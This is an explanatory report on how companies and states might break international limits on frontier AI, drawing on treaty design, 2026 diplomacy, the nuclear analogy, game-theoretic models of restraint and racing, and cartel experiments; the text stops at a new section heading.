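# Profit-driven and security-driven defection from international limits on AI

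## What restraint, defection and the two motives mean

An international limit on artificial intelligence (AI) would be an agreement among governments to restrict the building or use of the most capable AI systems, as earlier treaties restricted warships, missile defences and chemicals that damage the ozone layer. No binding limit of this kind exists as of December 2026. Researchers have proposed several, mostly because they worry that advanced systems could escape human control, help someone start a pandemic or unsettle the military balance between great powers. An agreement would have to hold against companies racing for revenue and states racing for military advantage. A large fine may stop a company but have little effect on a defence ministry, and inspectors at military sites would miss a training run above the permitted size in a commercial data centre. The design of a limit therefore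 depends on which of the two pressures is harder to contain.

A restraint is an agreed limit on building, training or deploying AI systems, or on how fast they improve. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

### What a limit could cover

The easiest limit to write into a treaty is a cap on training compute, the number of calculations a developer runs over data to make a model. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, starts from such a cap and imagines the NATO countries and China signing it. The cap would slow progress without halting it, because better data and algorithms would still produce stronger models from the same compute.

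A treaty could instead forbid systems with particular abilities, such as copying themselves without help, doing a large share of today's mental work or carrying out cyberattacks above a set level. Such a capability threshold would restrict the danger more directly than a cap on training size, which is only a proxy for it. Finke still finds the cap more promising for now, because nobody has defined these abilities in a way that a determined developer couldn't get around.

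Governments could also agree on pacing, which means slowing how fast capabilities improve without stopping development. Some company heads say they would welcome this. Governments could also limit deployment, but a rule that covered only public release would leave a gap, because much of a model's value can come from internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation before or without releasing it. A company could still use a model it was forbidden to release for its own research.

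Any of these limits needs terms for loosening it and for leaving it. Finke examined eight treaty regimes on weapons, climate and the ozone layer and found that none specified when the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. The texts mainly cover withdrawal by a single state. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts the spread of nuclear weapons, in 2003, and many other parties still do not recognise that withdrawal.

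For AI, Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not accept these conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. This notice period is based on the fastest build of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months, so signatories would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

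Profit and security motives affect different parts of this design. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet the conditions for a higher cap, whether or not this serves the drafters' purpose. The withdrawal clause is meant to address a state's fear that an outsider will overtake it.

### Who breaks a limit, and why

Defection means breaking, evading, leaving or refusing to join an agreed restraint in order to gain from others' compliance. For example, a state defects if it stays outside a treaty so that its companies can sell what the members have stopped making, but not if it quits because it thinks the treaty is useless.

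Companies do most of the AI development that a treaty between states would limit. In 2014 academic institutions released most machine-learning models, whereas in 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked, according to Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*. International organisations are poorly suited to including private companies directly and often oppose doing so. A treaty therefore applies to a company through its government, which has to pass and enforce a law. The company can cause a breach by hiding a training run from its regulator, or the government can cause one by running a secret programme or quietly ceasing to enforce the law.

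Profit-driven defection is defection whose main expected gain is revenue, market share or return to investors. Suppose a treaty caps training size, and a company learns that a competitor will launch a better coding assistant in the spring. Its managers carry out one oversized training run, report it to the regulator as three smaller ones and release their own product first. Their government is unaware of the violation and would fine the company if it found out.

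Security-driven defection is defection whose main expected gain is military advantage, or safety from a rival's advantage. Suppose a state has signed the same treaty, and its intelligence service mistakenly reports that a rival is training a forbidden model to attack power grids. The defence ministry trains a model above the cap at a military site to find the weak points in its own country's grid first. The programme costs money and brings in no revenue. If the rival finds out, it has a reason to start the programme it was wrongly suspected of running. Scholars of international relations call this pattern the security dilemma: steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond.

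Real cases may be harder to sort because a single breach can serve both motives. For example, a company might train past the cap to win customers, while officials who know about the run keep quiet because the army wants the model. One way to separate the motives is to consider what would happen without each one. If the army lost interest, the regulator might enforce the cap and stop the run. If the customers disappeared, the company might have no reason to pay for the run, even if the army still wanted the model. If the breach needs both motives, removing either one restores compliance, but if either is enough by itself, an agreement has to deal with both.

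People's stated motives are of limited help here. A company with commercial reasons to oppose a limit can use race framing, the argument that a country must not slow its AI companies because a rival country would overtake it. A government can make the same argument on behalf of an industry it wants to promote. Profit-driven and security-driven conduct can also look alike. In his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage argues that fierce rivalry leads both companies and countries to cut corners on safety, and that this is already happening in the commercial sector.

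### How to compare the motives

How much a cheater gains may depend on its motive. A company that cheats may be content with higher revenue even if its competitors also do well. A state that faces a military rival may care more about relative gains, or what it gains compared with that rival, so even a small lead could be worth a great deal to it.

Patience matters because the gains from cheating usually come at once, while the harm from a collapsed agreement comes later. Economists express patience as a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much an actor values a payoff in the next period relative to the same payoff now. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 100 next year is worth 90 today. With a factor of 0.5, it is worth only 50, which makes a quick gain from cheating far more attractive. Neither companies nor states have a fixed discount factor. A start-up that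 must raise money within months and a government that fears an imminent attack may both be very impatient.

A third party can punish only the violations it can detect. AI makes it hard to verify that parties are keeping an agreement. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so closely integrated, and so often identical in function, that inspectors would need to look into both military and economic secrets. This problem applies to company sites as well as military ones, although a national regulator can demand documents from a domestic company that a foreign inspector could not demand from an army.

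The available punishments also differ. A government can fine a company, close its data centre or prosecute its managers, but no one has that authority over a great power. Under Finke's pessimistic assumptions, a great power would face only minor material penalties and would comply mainly to protect its reputation. No state has agreed to the stronger arrangements that some researchers have proposed, in which signatories jointly hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any one of them can halt development by withholding its key.

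The last point of comparison is who writes the rules. An actor that can weaken a limit before it takes effect does not need to break it afterwards. States negotiate treaties openly and can refuse terms they dislike. Companies have to work through governments, which creates a risk of regulatory capture, the shaping of rules or regulators to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. Just Security suggests that the largest companies call for regulation partly because they hope friendly rules will secure their position and raise their competitors' costs.

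Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and firms that would enforce standards for distinguishing military systems from civilian ones. Firms would have commercial reasons to join, including higher prices from government buyers and the fear of exclusion from lucrative markets. The profit motive would then favour compliance, at least for members. But those firms would also help write the standards, and could shape them to serve their own interests.

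### International proposals in December 2026

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but not to limit it. After a summit in Washington in September, the White House announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. The Chinese State Council confirmed the arrangement in nearly the same words but used "AI" instead of the American term; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though analysts saw some value in working groups that could keep disputes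 from escalating.

In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and Chinese governments would use the dialogue to share methods for testing models and alert each other to serious incidents while they went on competing (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). The plan includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

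Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, a point he thought had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which is plainly race framing. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips that week. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the military understanding will work. Even if both armies honour it, it covers who gives an order and does not limit the size or capability of new models or how fast they are developed.

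Xi has asked for more AI safeguards than Trump will accept. At the White House in September, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). In November, Xi called for cooperation on safety and Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Xi's appeals are weak evidence that China would keep to a limit. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a limit that kept American models where they are would give China time to catch up.

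Britain has made the broadest recent proposal by a government. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain will pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. None limits the size of training runs or the pace of development.

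*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that Britain also plans to seek this agreement before introducing its own dedicated AI law. This will delay the kind of statute that would make a compact binding on companies there. The compact also faces opposition within the G20. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington would press members, ahead of the December leaders' summit in Miami, not to create new AI oversight bodies.

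### The nuclear comparison

Much of the thinking about AI limits borrows from nuclear arms control. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works cover the early years of a transformative technology, rivalry between states, international institutions and treaties, and domestic safety rules.

Scholars compare AI with nuclear weapons partly because nuclear strategists developed a vocabulary for deterrence and stability. Nuclear history also offers warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance, and that an AI agreement that locks in one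 country's lead would look no fairer to that country's rivals. They add that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. Other writers value the Baruch Plan despite its failure because it shows that governments have seriously discussed giving up control of a decisive technology.

The reasons for distrust are mostly practical. Inspectors can count and weigh uranium, but software is intangible and changes quickly. AI development moves faster than institutions usually respond, and no event has produced the agreement about danger that followed Hiroshima. Several authors answer that a treaty could control advanced chips as nuclear treaties control fissile material. Chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain, but they are harder to detect than radioactive material, and controlling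 them does little once someone has released a trained model for others to copy.

Hatz concludes that the comparison is still useful despite such differences, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The choice of works favours that conclusion, because Hatz left out writing that did not engage closely with a nuclear case or made no recommendations for AI. Authors who dismiss the analogy briefly would therefore mostly be missing from the 43 works.

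Private industry's leading role in AI is the difference from nuclear technology that matters most for comparing motives. Governments controlled nuclear technology from early on, so we can learn much from its history about states that fear each other, but less about companies that evade a limit for revenue. Most of the scholars Hatz reviews also decline to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, since AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Stafford and colleagues tried to capture both the security and commercial sides of AI competition by combining the security dilemma of a nuclear arms race with the uncertainty and first-mover advantage of a race for a patent.

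## What game theory predicts for firms and for states

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Economists use it to explain why cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high, last or collapse. Political scientists use it to explain arms races. The same game can describe two companies or two states under an AI limit, which makes it easier to see which differences between companies and states affect the outcome.

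### A repeated game of restraint

Suppose two players have agreed to a limit. In each period, perhaps a year, each player either keeps to the limit or cheats. If both keep to it, each gets a payoff of 10. If one cheats alone, it gets 15 and the other gets 2. If both cheat, they are racing, and each gets 6. These numbers are illustrative.

In a single period, the players face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by cheating whatever the other does, getting 15 instead of 10 if the other complies and 6 instead of 2 if the other cheats. Both therefore cheat and get 6, although both would have preferred the 10 they would get if both complied.

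Repeating the game can change the result, because each player can respond to what the other did earlier. The harshest response is a "grim trigger", which means keeping to the limit until the other player cheats and then racing forever. Against this strategy, a cheater gets 15 once and 6 in every later period, while an honest player gets 10 every time. A cheater therefore gains 5 now and loses 4 in each later period, a loss worth 4d/(1 − d) today if d is the discount factor. Keeping to the limit is at least as good as cheating if this loss is at least 5, so d must be at least 5/9, or about 0.56. The same threshold comes from dividing the gain from cheating (15 − 10) by the drop from cheating to racing (15 − 6).

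This condition is easy to meet, because a discount factor of 0.56 corresponds to an interest rate of 80% per period, far above what an established company pays to borrow. But meeting it only makes restraint possible, since two players who each expect the other to race will race no matter how patient they are.

The calculation also assumes that the other player notices the cheating immediately. If cheating goes unseen for four periods, the cheater gets 15 four times before the race begins. Restraint then requires d⁴ to be at least 5/9, which raises the threshold for d to 0.86, equivalent to an interest rate of about 16%. A hidden training run and a secret military programme could take very different lengths of time to find, so the threshold may differ between companies and states even if their payoffs are the same.

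### Relative gains

So far, each player has cared only about its own payoff. Joseph Grieco, a realist political scientist, argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that states also care about how much their rivals gain. Realists hold that states must ensure their own survival because no world government protects them. In Grieco's view, a state may refuse an agreement that would make it much richer if its partner would gain even more, since the partner could later use that advantage against it.

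Grieco expressed this as U = V − k(W − V), where V is a state's own payoff, W is its rival's and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them. With k = 0 the state cares only about its own payoff. The table shows the effect of k = 1.

| Outcome | Own payoff (V) | Rival's payoff (W) | Utility (U) with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the limit | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cheating alone | 15 | 2 | 28 |
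| Holding back while the rival cheats | 2 | 15 | −11 |
| Both race | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A successful cheater now values its 13-point lead as well as its payoff of 15, for a total of 28. The threshold rises to (28 − 10)/(28 − 6), or 0.82, and to 0.89 with k = 2. It never reaches 1, so in this game a sufficiently patient state can keep to a limit however much it cares about relative gains.

Unequal terms make agreement harder. Suppose a limit is worth 9 to the leading state and 13 to its rival, because it lets the rival catch up. With k = 1, the leader values the agreement at only 5 and refuses to sign, since racing is worth 6. With k = 0.5, it values the agreement at 7 and accepts.

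Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, objected that Grieco had neglected what happens to a state without an agreement. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains more. Lieshout also showed that Grieco's formula permits more cooperation than Grieco intended. If a state expects 25 from an agreement and its partner expects 60, a k of 0.7 gives 25 − 0.7 × (60 − 25) = 0.5. Because the result is above zero, the state would accept a deal that gives its partner more than twice as much.

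In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), Duncan Snidal accepted that relative gains hinder cooperation between two states but argued that they matter much less when there are more states. For example, a deal might bring one state 2 and its partner 6. If they are the only two states and the first gives the gap in gains as much weight as its own gain (k = 1), it values the deal at 2 − (6 − 2) = −2 and rejects it. If there are also eight other states that gain nothing, the average gain among the first state's nine rivals is only 0.67. If the first state compares itself with that average, it values the deal at 2 − (0.67 − 2) = 3.33, because it moves ahead of the eight other states even though it falls behind its partner.

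Robert Powell focused on how much states lose by going to war. If they lose little, a state that gains more now can attack later, so its rival cannot safely accept the gap. If war would be ruinous for both, the gap matters less. Grieco replied to Powell and Snidal in an exchange published as *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). He accused Snidal of choosing assumptions that avoided the realist argument. He found Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other reasons why states care about relative gains.

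Snidal's argument offers little reassurance about an AI limit that depends mainly on the United States and China, which is close to the two-player case. Powell's is more encouraging as long as both countries have nuclear weapons that the other cannot destroy in a first strike, but AI could weaken this protection. In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Trager (2024) modelled states that arm over many periods. He found that a shift from extreme defensive to extreme offensive advantage moves them out of a peaceful equilibrium, in which no state can do better by changing only its own strategy. Arms can also benefit a state without a war. In Fearon's (2018) model in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, they help a state get its way in disputes over other issues.

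### A lead that lasts

The grim trigger works only if the injured player can still hurt the cheater. With AI, a cheater might get so far ahead that its rival could never catch up. Suppose cheating wins a permanent lead with probability p. If it does, the cheater gets 15 in every period; otherwise the race begins and it gets 6. Its average payoff after the first period is 6 + 9p, and the threshold becomes 5/(9(1 − p)).

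If p is 0.3, the threshold is 0.79. At p = 4/9 it reaches 1, because the cheater can then expect an average of 10 in later periods, as much as it would get from restraint, and has already gained the extra 5. From that point, no discount factor below 1 is enough to deter cheating, however patient the players are.

Restraint is much harder to sustain when players care about relative gains. With k = 1, a permanent lead is worth 28 per period, and restraint becomes impossible once p, the chance of a permanent lead, reaches 2/11, or about 18%. If both kinds of player put that chance at 30%, a patient company that cared only about its own revenue could keep to the limit, but a state with k = 1 would cheat however patient it was.

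### The fear of trusting a cheater

The first threshold does not depend on the payoff of 2 for holding back while the rival cheats, because each player assumes that the other will start out honest. The threshold would still be 0.56 if that payoff were −100. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that this payoff drives the security dilemma most strongly. A state that could not survive a betrayal has to act before it knows what its rival intends.

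The more a state could lose by trusting a dishonest rival, the less doubt it takes to make racing the better choice. Suppose a state with a discount factor of 0.9 thinks its rival may be planning to race whatever happens. If the rival is honest, restraint is worth 100 over time and cheating 69, so the state gains 31 by trusting it. If the rival is dishonest, the state loses 4 by trusting it, because it gets 2 instead of 6 in the first period. The state should keep to the limit unless it thinks the chance of dishonesty is above 89%. But if misplaced trust could mean a lost war, worth −100, the loss rises to 106, and the state should race once the chance of dishonesty passes 23%.

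Jervis compared this problem with the stag hunt, a story from Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if everyone stays at their post, and they all prefer stag to rabbit. But a hunter who suspects that another will run off after a rabbit should go after one too. Distrust is the only reason to cheat in the stag hunt, whereas a player in the prisoner's dilemma wants to cheat even when sure that the other won't.

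Jervis took an example of such reasoning from a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the Persian-Afghan border. The memorandum compared the results if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone did, and if both did, and recommended building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. Arguments that frame AI as a race have the same flaw when they compare only an American lead with a Chinese one.

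States can reduce the fear of betrayal by making themselves harder to defeat, which lets them wait for clear evidence before responding. They can also allow inspections, or divide an agreement into small steps so that a single betrayal does little harm. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts even thought both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, since a less vulnerable rival would have less reason to strike first.

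### Which numbers fit firms and which fit states

Companies differ from states most clearly in how well money can change their choices. A company with a discount factor of 0.5 is slightly too impatient to choose restraint in the original game, because restraint is worth 20 to it over time and cheating is worth 21. A fine of 2 in the following period removes the temptation. A state with the same patience and k = 1 values cheating at 34, so deterring it would take a loss of 28 in the following period. That loss is fourteen times the company's fine, and no regulator could impose it on a state.

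A government can also compensate companies that keep to a limit. Jervis illustrated the logic with a 1970s proposal to guarantee white Rhodesians a fair price for their property if they emigrated. The guarantee would have removed their fear of being among the last to leave and getting almost nothing, even though it might seem to encourage emigration. In the same way, a company would have less reason to cheat first if it knew it would be compensated when a competitor cheated.

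Companies can also go bankrupt, which makes the future less valuable to them. A company with a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% chance of failing in each period has an effective discount factor of 0.81. That is high enough to deter cheating if others detect it immediately, but too low if it goes undetected for four periods. With that delay, even a 5% chance of failure would be too high. A company has even more reason to cheat if it expects the forbidden model to save it from bankruptcy. A profitable technology company with large cash reserves may therefore be easier to restrain than a start-up that depends on its next funding round.

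Cartels provide some evidence about how companies behave in such games. They are illegal in many countries, so their members can't ask a court to enforce the agreement and have to rely on threats and patience, as states do. In theory, larger cartels are harder to sustain. If n firms share a monopoly profit equally, a firm that undercuts the others can take all of it for one period before a price war reduces profits to zero. Firms will then keep to the agreement only if their discount factor is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms and 0.9 for ten. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, lists the number of competitors first among the relevant factors. Adding players therefore increases the ordinary temptation to cheat, even though it weakens the concern about relative gains that Snidal studied.

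Many economists have followed George Stigler in expecting this temptation to destroy most cartels. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed the empirical studies and found that many survive. Cartels lasted about five years on average, although this average combines a short-lived group and a long-lived one. Cheating ended them only occasionally. The main problems were new competitors and the need to adjust the agreement when conditions changed, and price wars often grew out of bargaining over these adjustments. An AI limit would face both problems, since companies in non-member countries could enter the market and better algorithms would keep changing what a fixed compute cap allows.

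Cartels seem to last longer when their members are patient, as the theory predicts. In *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (2015), Levenstein and Suslow studied more than 500 price-fixing cartels that the US Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. The cartels were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high, which is when future profits are worth less. The sample leaves out cartels that escaped prosecution, and those may have been more stable. *Tacit Collusion under Interest Rate Fluctuations* (Dal Bó, 2002) showed that in theory the volatility of the discount factor matters as well as its level. This is a concern for AI companies whose access to capital depends on investors' changing moods.

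The cartel record probably understates how well companies would comply with an AI limit backed by a regulator. But it may overstate compliance in another way, because a cartel raises its members' profits and an AI limit might not. The game is set up so that a limit does, with a payoff of 10 for mutual restraint and only 6 for racing. This could be true if companies are spending heavily to match each other, but not for a company that expected to win the race.

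Relative gains can matter to companies too. In a market where the best model takes nearly all the customers, a competitor's success reduces a company's revenue. Cheating successfully could then be worth 28 instead of 15 to a company that cared only about money, which would put its threshold at 0.82, the same as for a state with k = 1. Such a company might also see a good chance of a permanent lead. But its owners would lose at most their investment, while a state could lose its independence.

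### Trading technology for restraint

No court can enforce a deal between great powers, so if a leading state pays a lagging one not to develop a technology, the laggard can take the money and continue developing it. Regular payments solve this problem, but as the leader's advantage grows, it has less to fear from a race and will eventually stop paying. The laggard can foresee this and has reason to resume racing while it still has a chance, so the deal may never begin.

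*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) proposed offering technology as the incentive instead. In its model, two states do research that produces useful discoveries at random and sometimes causes accidents that harm both. At some unknown point a discovery leads to "transformative AI", which brings a lasting benefit to the first state to reach it and a lasting loss to the other. Under the deal, the laggard stops its research, and whenever the leader makes a new discovery it hands over an older one. The gap between them stays the same, so the laggard can still credibly threaten to return to the race if the leader stops sharing.

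Whether such a deal can hold depends on the size of the gap. When ordinary AI advances bring small benefits, a larger lead helps because a laggard with no hope of winning gives up. When they bring larger benefits, the laggard keeps researching however far behind it is, and a deal can hold only if the gap is moderate. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, with a discount factor of 0.95, the deal works if the leader is two discoveries ahead. If it is one ahead, the laggard would rather try to overtake it. If it is three or more ahead, the leader would rather race than share. Higher stakes can make cooperation easier. If the harm from losing the race is reduced from 4 to 1, no deal is possible at any gap, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share in order to avoid one.

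Some of these deals hold even when monitoring is poor. Stafford and Trager considered a laggard that can do research in secret while it continues to receive the leader's technology. For some values of the model's parameters, the laggard would cheat, so the leader never agrees to share. But if transformative AI is far away, or accidents are likely or very harmful, secret research isn't worth the expense and risk. A deal can also work when the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, if the leader shares on a fixed schedule.

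Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that it should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Some countries without nuclear weapons could have built a bomb within a few years. Countries without the weapons objected to giving up that option without getting something in return, and the final text of 1968 promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. Some scholars doubt that this exchange was the purpose of the treaty, and there is evidence that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to seek weapons. Stafford and Trager answer that the promise was essential to getting the treaty accepted.

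Applied to AI, the deal would restrain only the country that is behind. The leader would continue towards transformative AI, with fewer accidents and less pressure to hurry. A government that wanted both countries to slow down would need a different agreement.

### Races that reward carelessness

A company or state can also race by cutting safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

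A success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to all teams. A team gets 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is its "enmity" towards the others. With e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and with e = 1 another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams slightly reduces its safety, s, its chance of winning rises in proportion to 1/µ, and each extra win is worth se to it, where e is the level of enmity. But it also raises the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when s = µ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With µ = 2 and full enmity (e = 1), two teams face no risk of disaster, while five face a 60% risk. Halving the enmity among the five reduces this to 20%.

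The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their capabilities. With two teams, µ = 2 and full enmity, the risk rises from zero to 33% if each team learns its own capability, and to 42% if each also learns the other's. A leader has a strong reason to cut safety when a competitor is close behind, but it can only respond to that competitor if it knows where it stands.

This result comes from a race that the teams run only once, so it doesn't necessarily count against inspections. Stafford and Trager point out that in a repeated contest, information also lets players punish cheating, which makes agreements possible. An inspection that confirmed compliance without revealing how far ahead anyone was would keep most of this benefit and avoid much of the danger.

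Enmity may be lower between companies that could license each other's technology than between hostile states. But it could be close to 1 for a company that expects to go bankrupt if it loses, and more companies than states are usually near the front of a race. The model therefore does not clearly favour either companies or states.

### Racing to superintelligence as a trust dilemma

The first game assumed that a player does best by being the only one to cheat. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reject this assumption for artificial superintelligence, an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. They accept the premises of the usual case for an American race to superintelligence, which are that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage and that states are well-informed and mainly want to survive. They argue that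 these premises make racing self-defeating.

If superintelligence could defeat any army, a rival that saw it coming might attack the developer's data centres and chip factories before the system was ready. If the developer lost control of the system, it would face the same overwhelming power. Losing control is more likely if capabilities rise very quickly, as they would have to for one state to get decisively ahead. The few people in charge of the system could also overpower their own country's institutions, so democracy in the United States might end if it won the race.

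Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a trust dilemma, their term for a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Mutual restraint is therefore stable even if the game is played only once, and it requires states to have confidence in each other but not patience. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it believes there is at least an 11% chance that its rival will do the same.

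Concern about relative gains does little to change this result. Under Grieco's formula, a state would prefer racing alone only if k were above 4. This fits Snidal's argument that such concern matters much less when the underlying game is not a prisoner's dilemma.

The fear of betrayal is a bigger problem. The 11% figure depends on racing together (1) being almost as bad as holding back alone (0). A government that thought submission to a rival was far worse than a dangerous race, and valued it at −100, would need to be 93% sure that the rival would hold back. In a similar example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence but a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not, so it goes ahead despite the danger to humanity. Verification could change that decision by bringing the 20% figure below 10%.

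They are hopeful about verifying limits on superintelligence, but not on AI in general, because its military and civilian uses are too hard to separate. They argue that a superintelligence project would look different from most civilian AI work and that the economy would not yet depend on it. This is doubtful if superintelligence is developed using the same commercial models and data centres as other AI. A cap on frontier training would also restrict products that companies already sell, so each company would still be tempted to cheat while the others complied.

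Companies may be in a different game even when states are in a trust dilemma. If a race causes a disaster, most of the harm falls on people outside the company, and its owners can lose no more than they invested. A company could therefore prefer racing alone to mutual restraint even when a government that counted the danger to its whole population would not. Governments do not perfectly protect their populations' interests either, because the leaders who would control a superintelligence might welcome the concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman treat as a cost to the state.

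### Assumptions behind the predictions

Most of these models treat a company or a state as one decision-maker with fixed goals. Under an AI treaty, a government would decide whether to comply while its companies decided whether to obey the government, and each would know that the other might benefit from ignoring violations. Adding together the thresholds from two separate games would not capture this interaction.

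The models also leave the most important values open. Nobody has measured k for the Chinese or American government, or the chance that one forbidden training run would bring a permanent lead. Laboratory experiments can test whether people respond to such values as the theory predicts, but they can't supply the values. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, modelled AI agreements that special chips would verify or enforce, and concluded that such agreements could be stable under reasonable assumptions. They list the model's simple payoffs and its all-or-nothing choices and outcomes as limitations.

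History is a reason to distrust the more hopeful results for states. The folk theorem, a standard result in game theory, shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation in many repeated games. But Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023), in *Why Does the Folk Theorem Do Not Seem to Work*, note that long periods of disarmed peace are rare, and that states instead cycle through peace, arms races and war. A later version of the paper explains these cycles with a model that combines growing military capabilities with the constraints diplomacy creates. Under some conditions in the model, an arms race or a war is inevitable even though the states will face each other repeatedly.

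## What experiments and simulation games show

Experiments can test some of these predictions, because researchers can change one condition, such as the number of players, while keeping the others the same. Nobody has run an experiment on real companies and governments under an AI limit. The nearest substitutes are laboratory markets, contests between small groups, surveys of policymakers and role-played AI races.

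### Restraint in laboratory markets

Economists study tacit collusion, in which firms hold back from competing without an explicit agreement, by having participants run imaginary firms. In a common version, the Cournot game, each participant repeatedly chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. This is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a participant cheats by raising output.

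A simple example shows why the number of firms matters. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output, and production costs nothing.

| | Two firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|
| Profit per firm if all hold back | 1,250 | 625 |
| Profit from cheating alone | 1,406 | 977 |
| Profit per firm if none holds back | 1,111 | 400 |

Cheating raises a firm's profit by 12.5% in the smaller market and by 56% in the four-firm market. Firms also lose more in the four-firm market if cooperation breaks down, so the minimum discount factor needed to sustain restraint rises only from about 0.53 to 0.61. But with four firms, a firm can punish a cheater only by raising its own output, which also lowers the price for the firms that complied.

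Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, found that, as expected, average output was closer to the collusive level in markets with two firms than in markets with four, and more of the two-firm markets were collusive. Most of the other experiments in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* had similar results. Fonseca and colleagues saw more restraint as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two. Waichman and colleagues saw more collusion with two firms than with three, but the difference was not statistically significant when managers played. Student experiments may therefore exaggerate how much the number of firms matters to experienced executives, although the manager sample may have been too small to show the effect.

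The participants in those two studies could not communicate in the markets that produced these results, and Roux and Thöni reproduced the difference between two and four firms in markets without punishment. Under an AI limit, by contrast, companies could discuss the terms, and a regulator could fine a cheater without harming the others. The experiments are therefore better evidence about voluntary restraint than about compliance with a law.

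Participants may also need a long time to learn restraint. People who copy the most profitable firm tend to expand production, because the largest producer earns the most whenever the price is above cost. In markets with two or three firms, Friedman and colleagues (2015) observed fierce competition in the first 25 to 50 periods, but the firms slowly became more collusive over 1,200 periods. AI companies would have far fewer rounds to learn.

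Judged only by the number of parties, an agreement between the United States and China looks more promising than one among half a dozen companies. But participants in these experimental markets compete only for money, and none can use a lead to threaten another's survival.

### Groups compete harder than individuals

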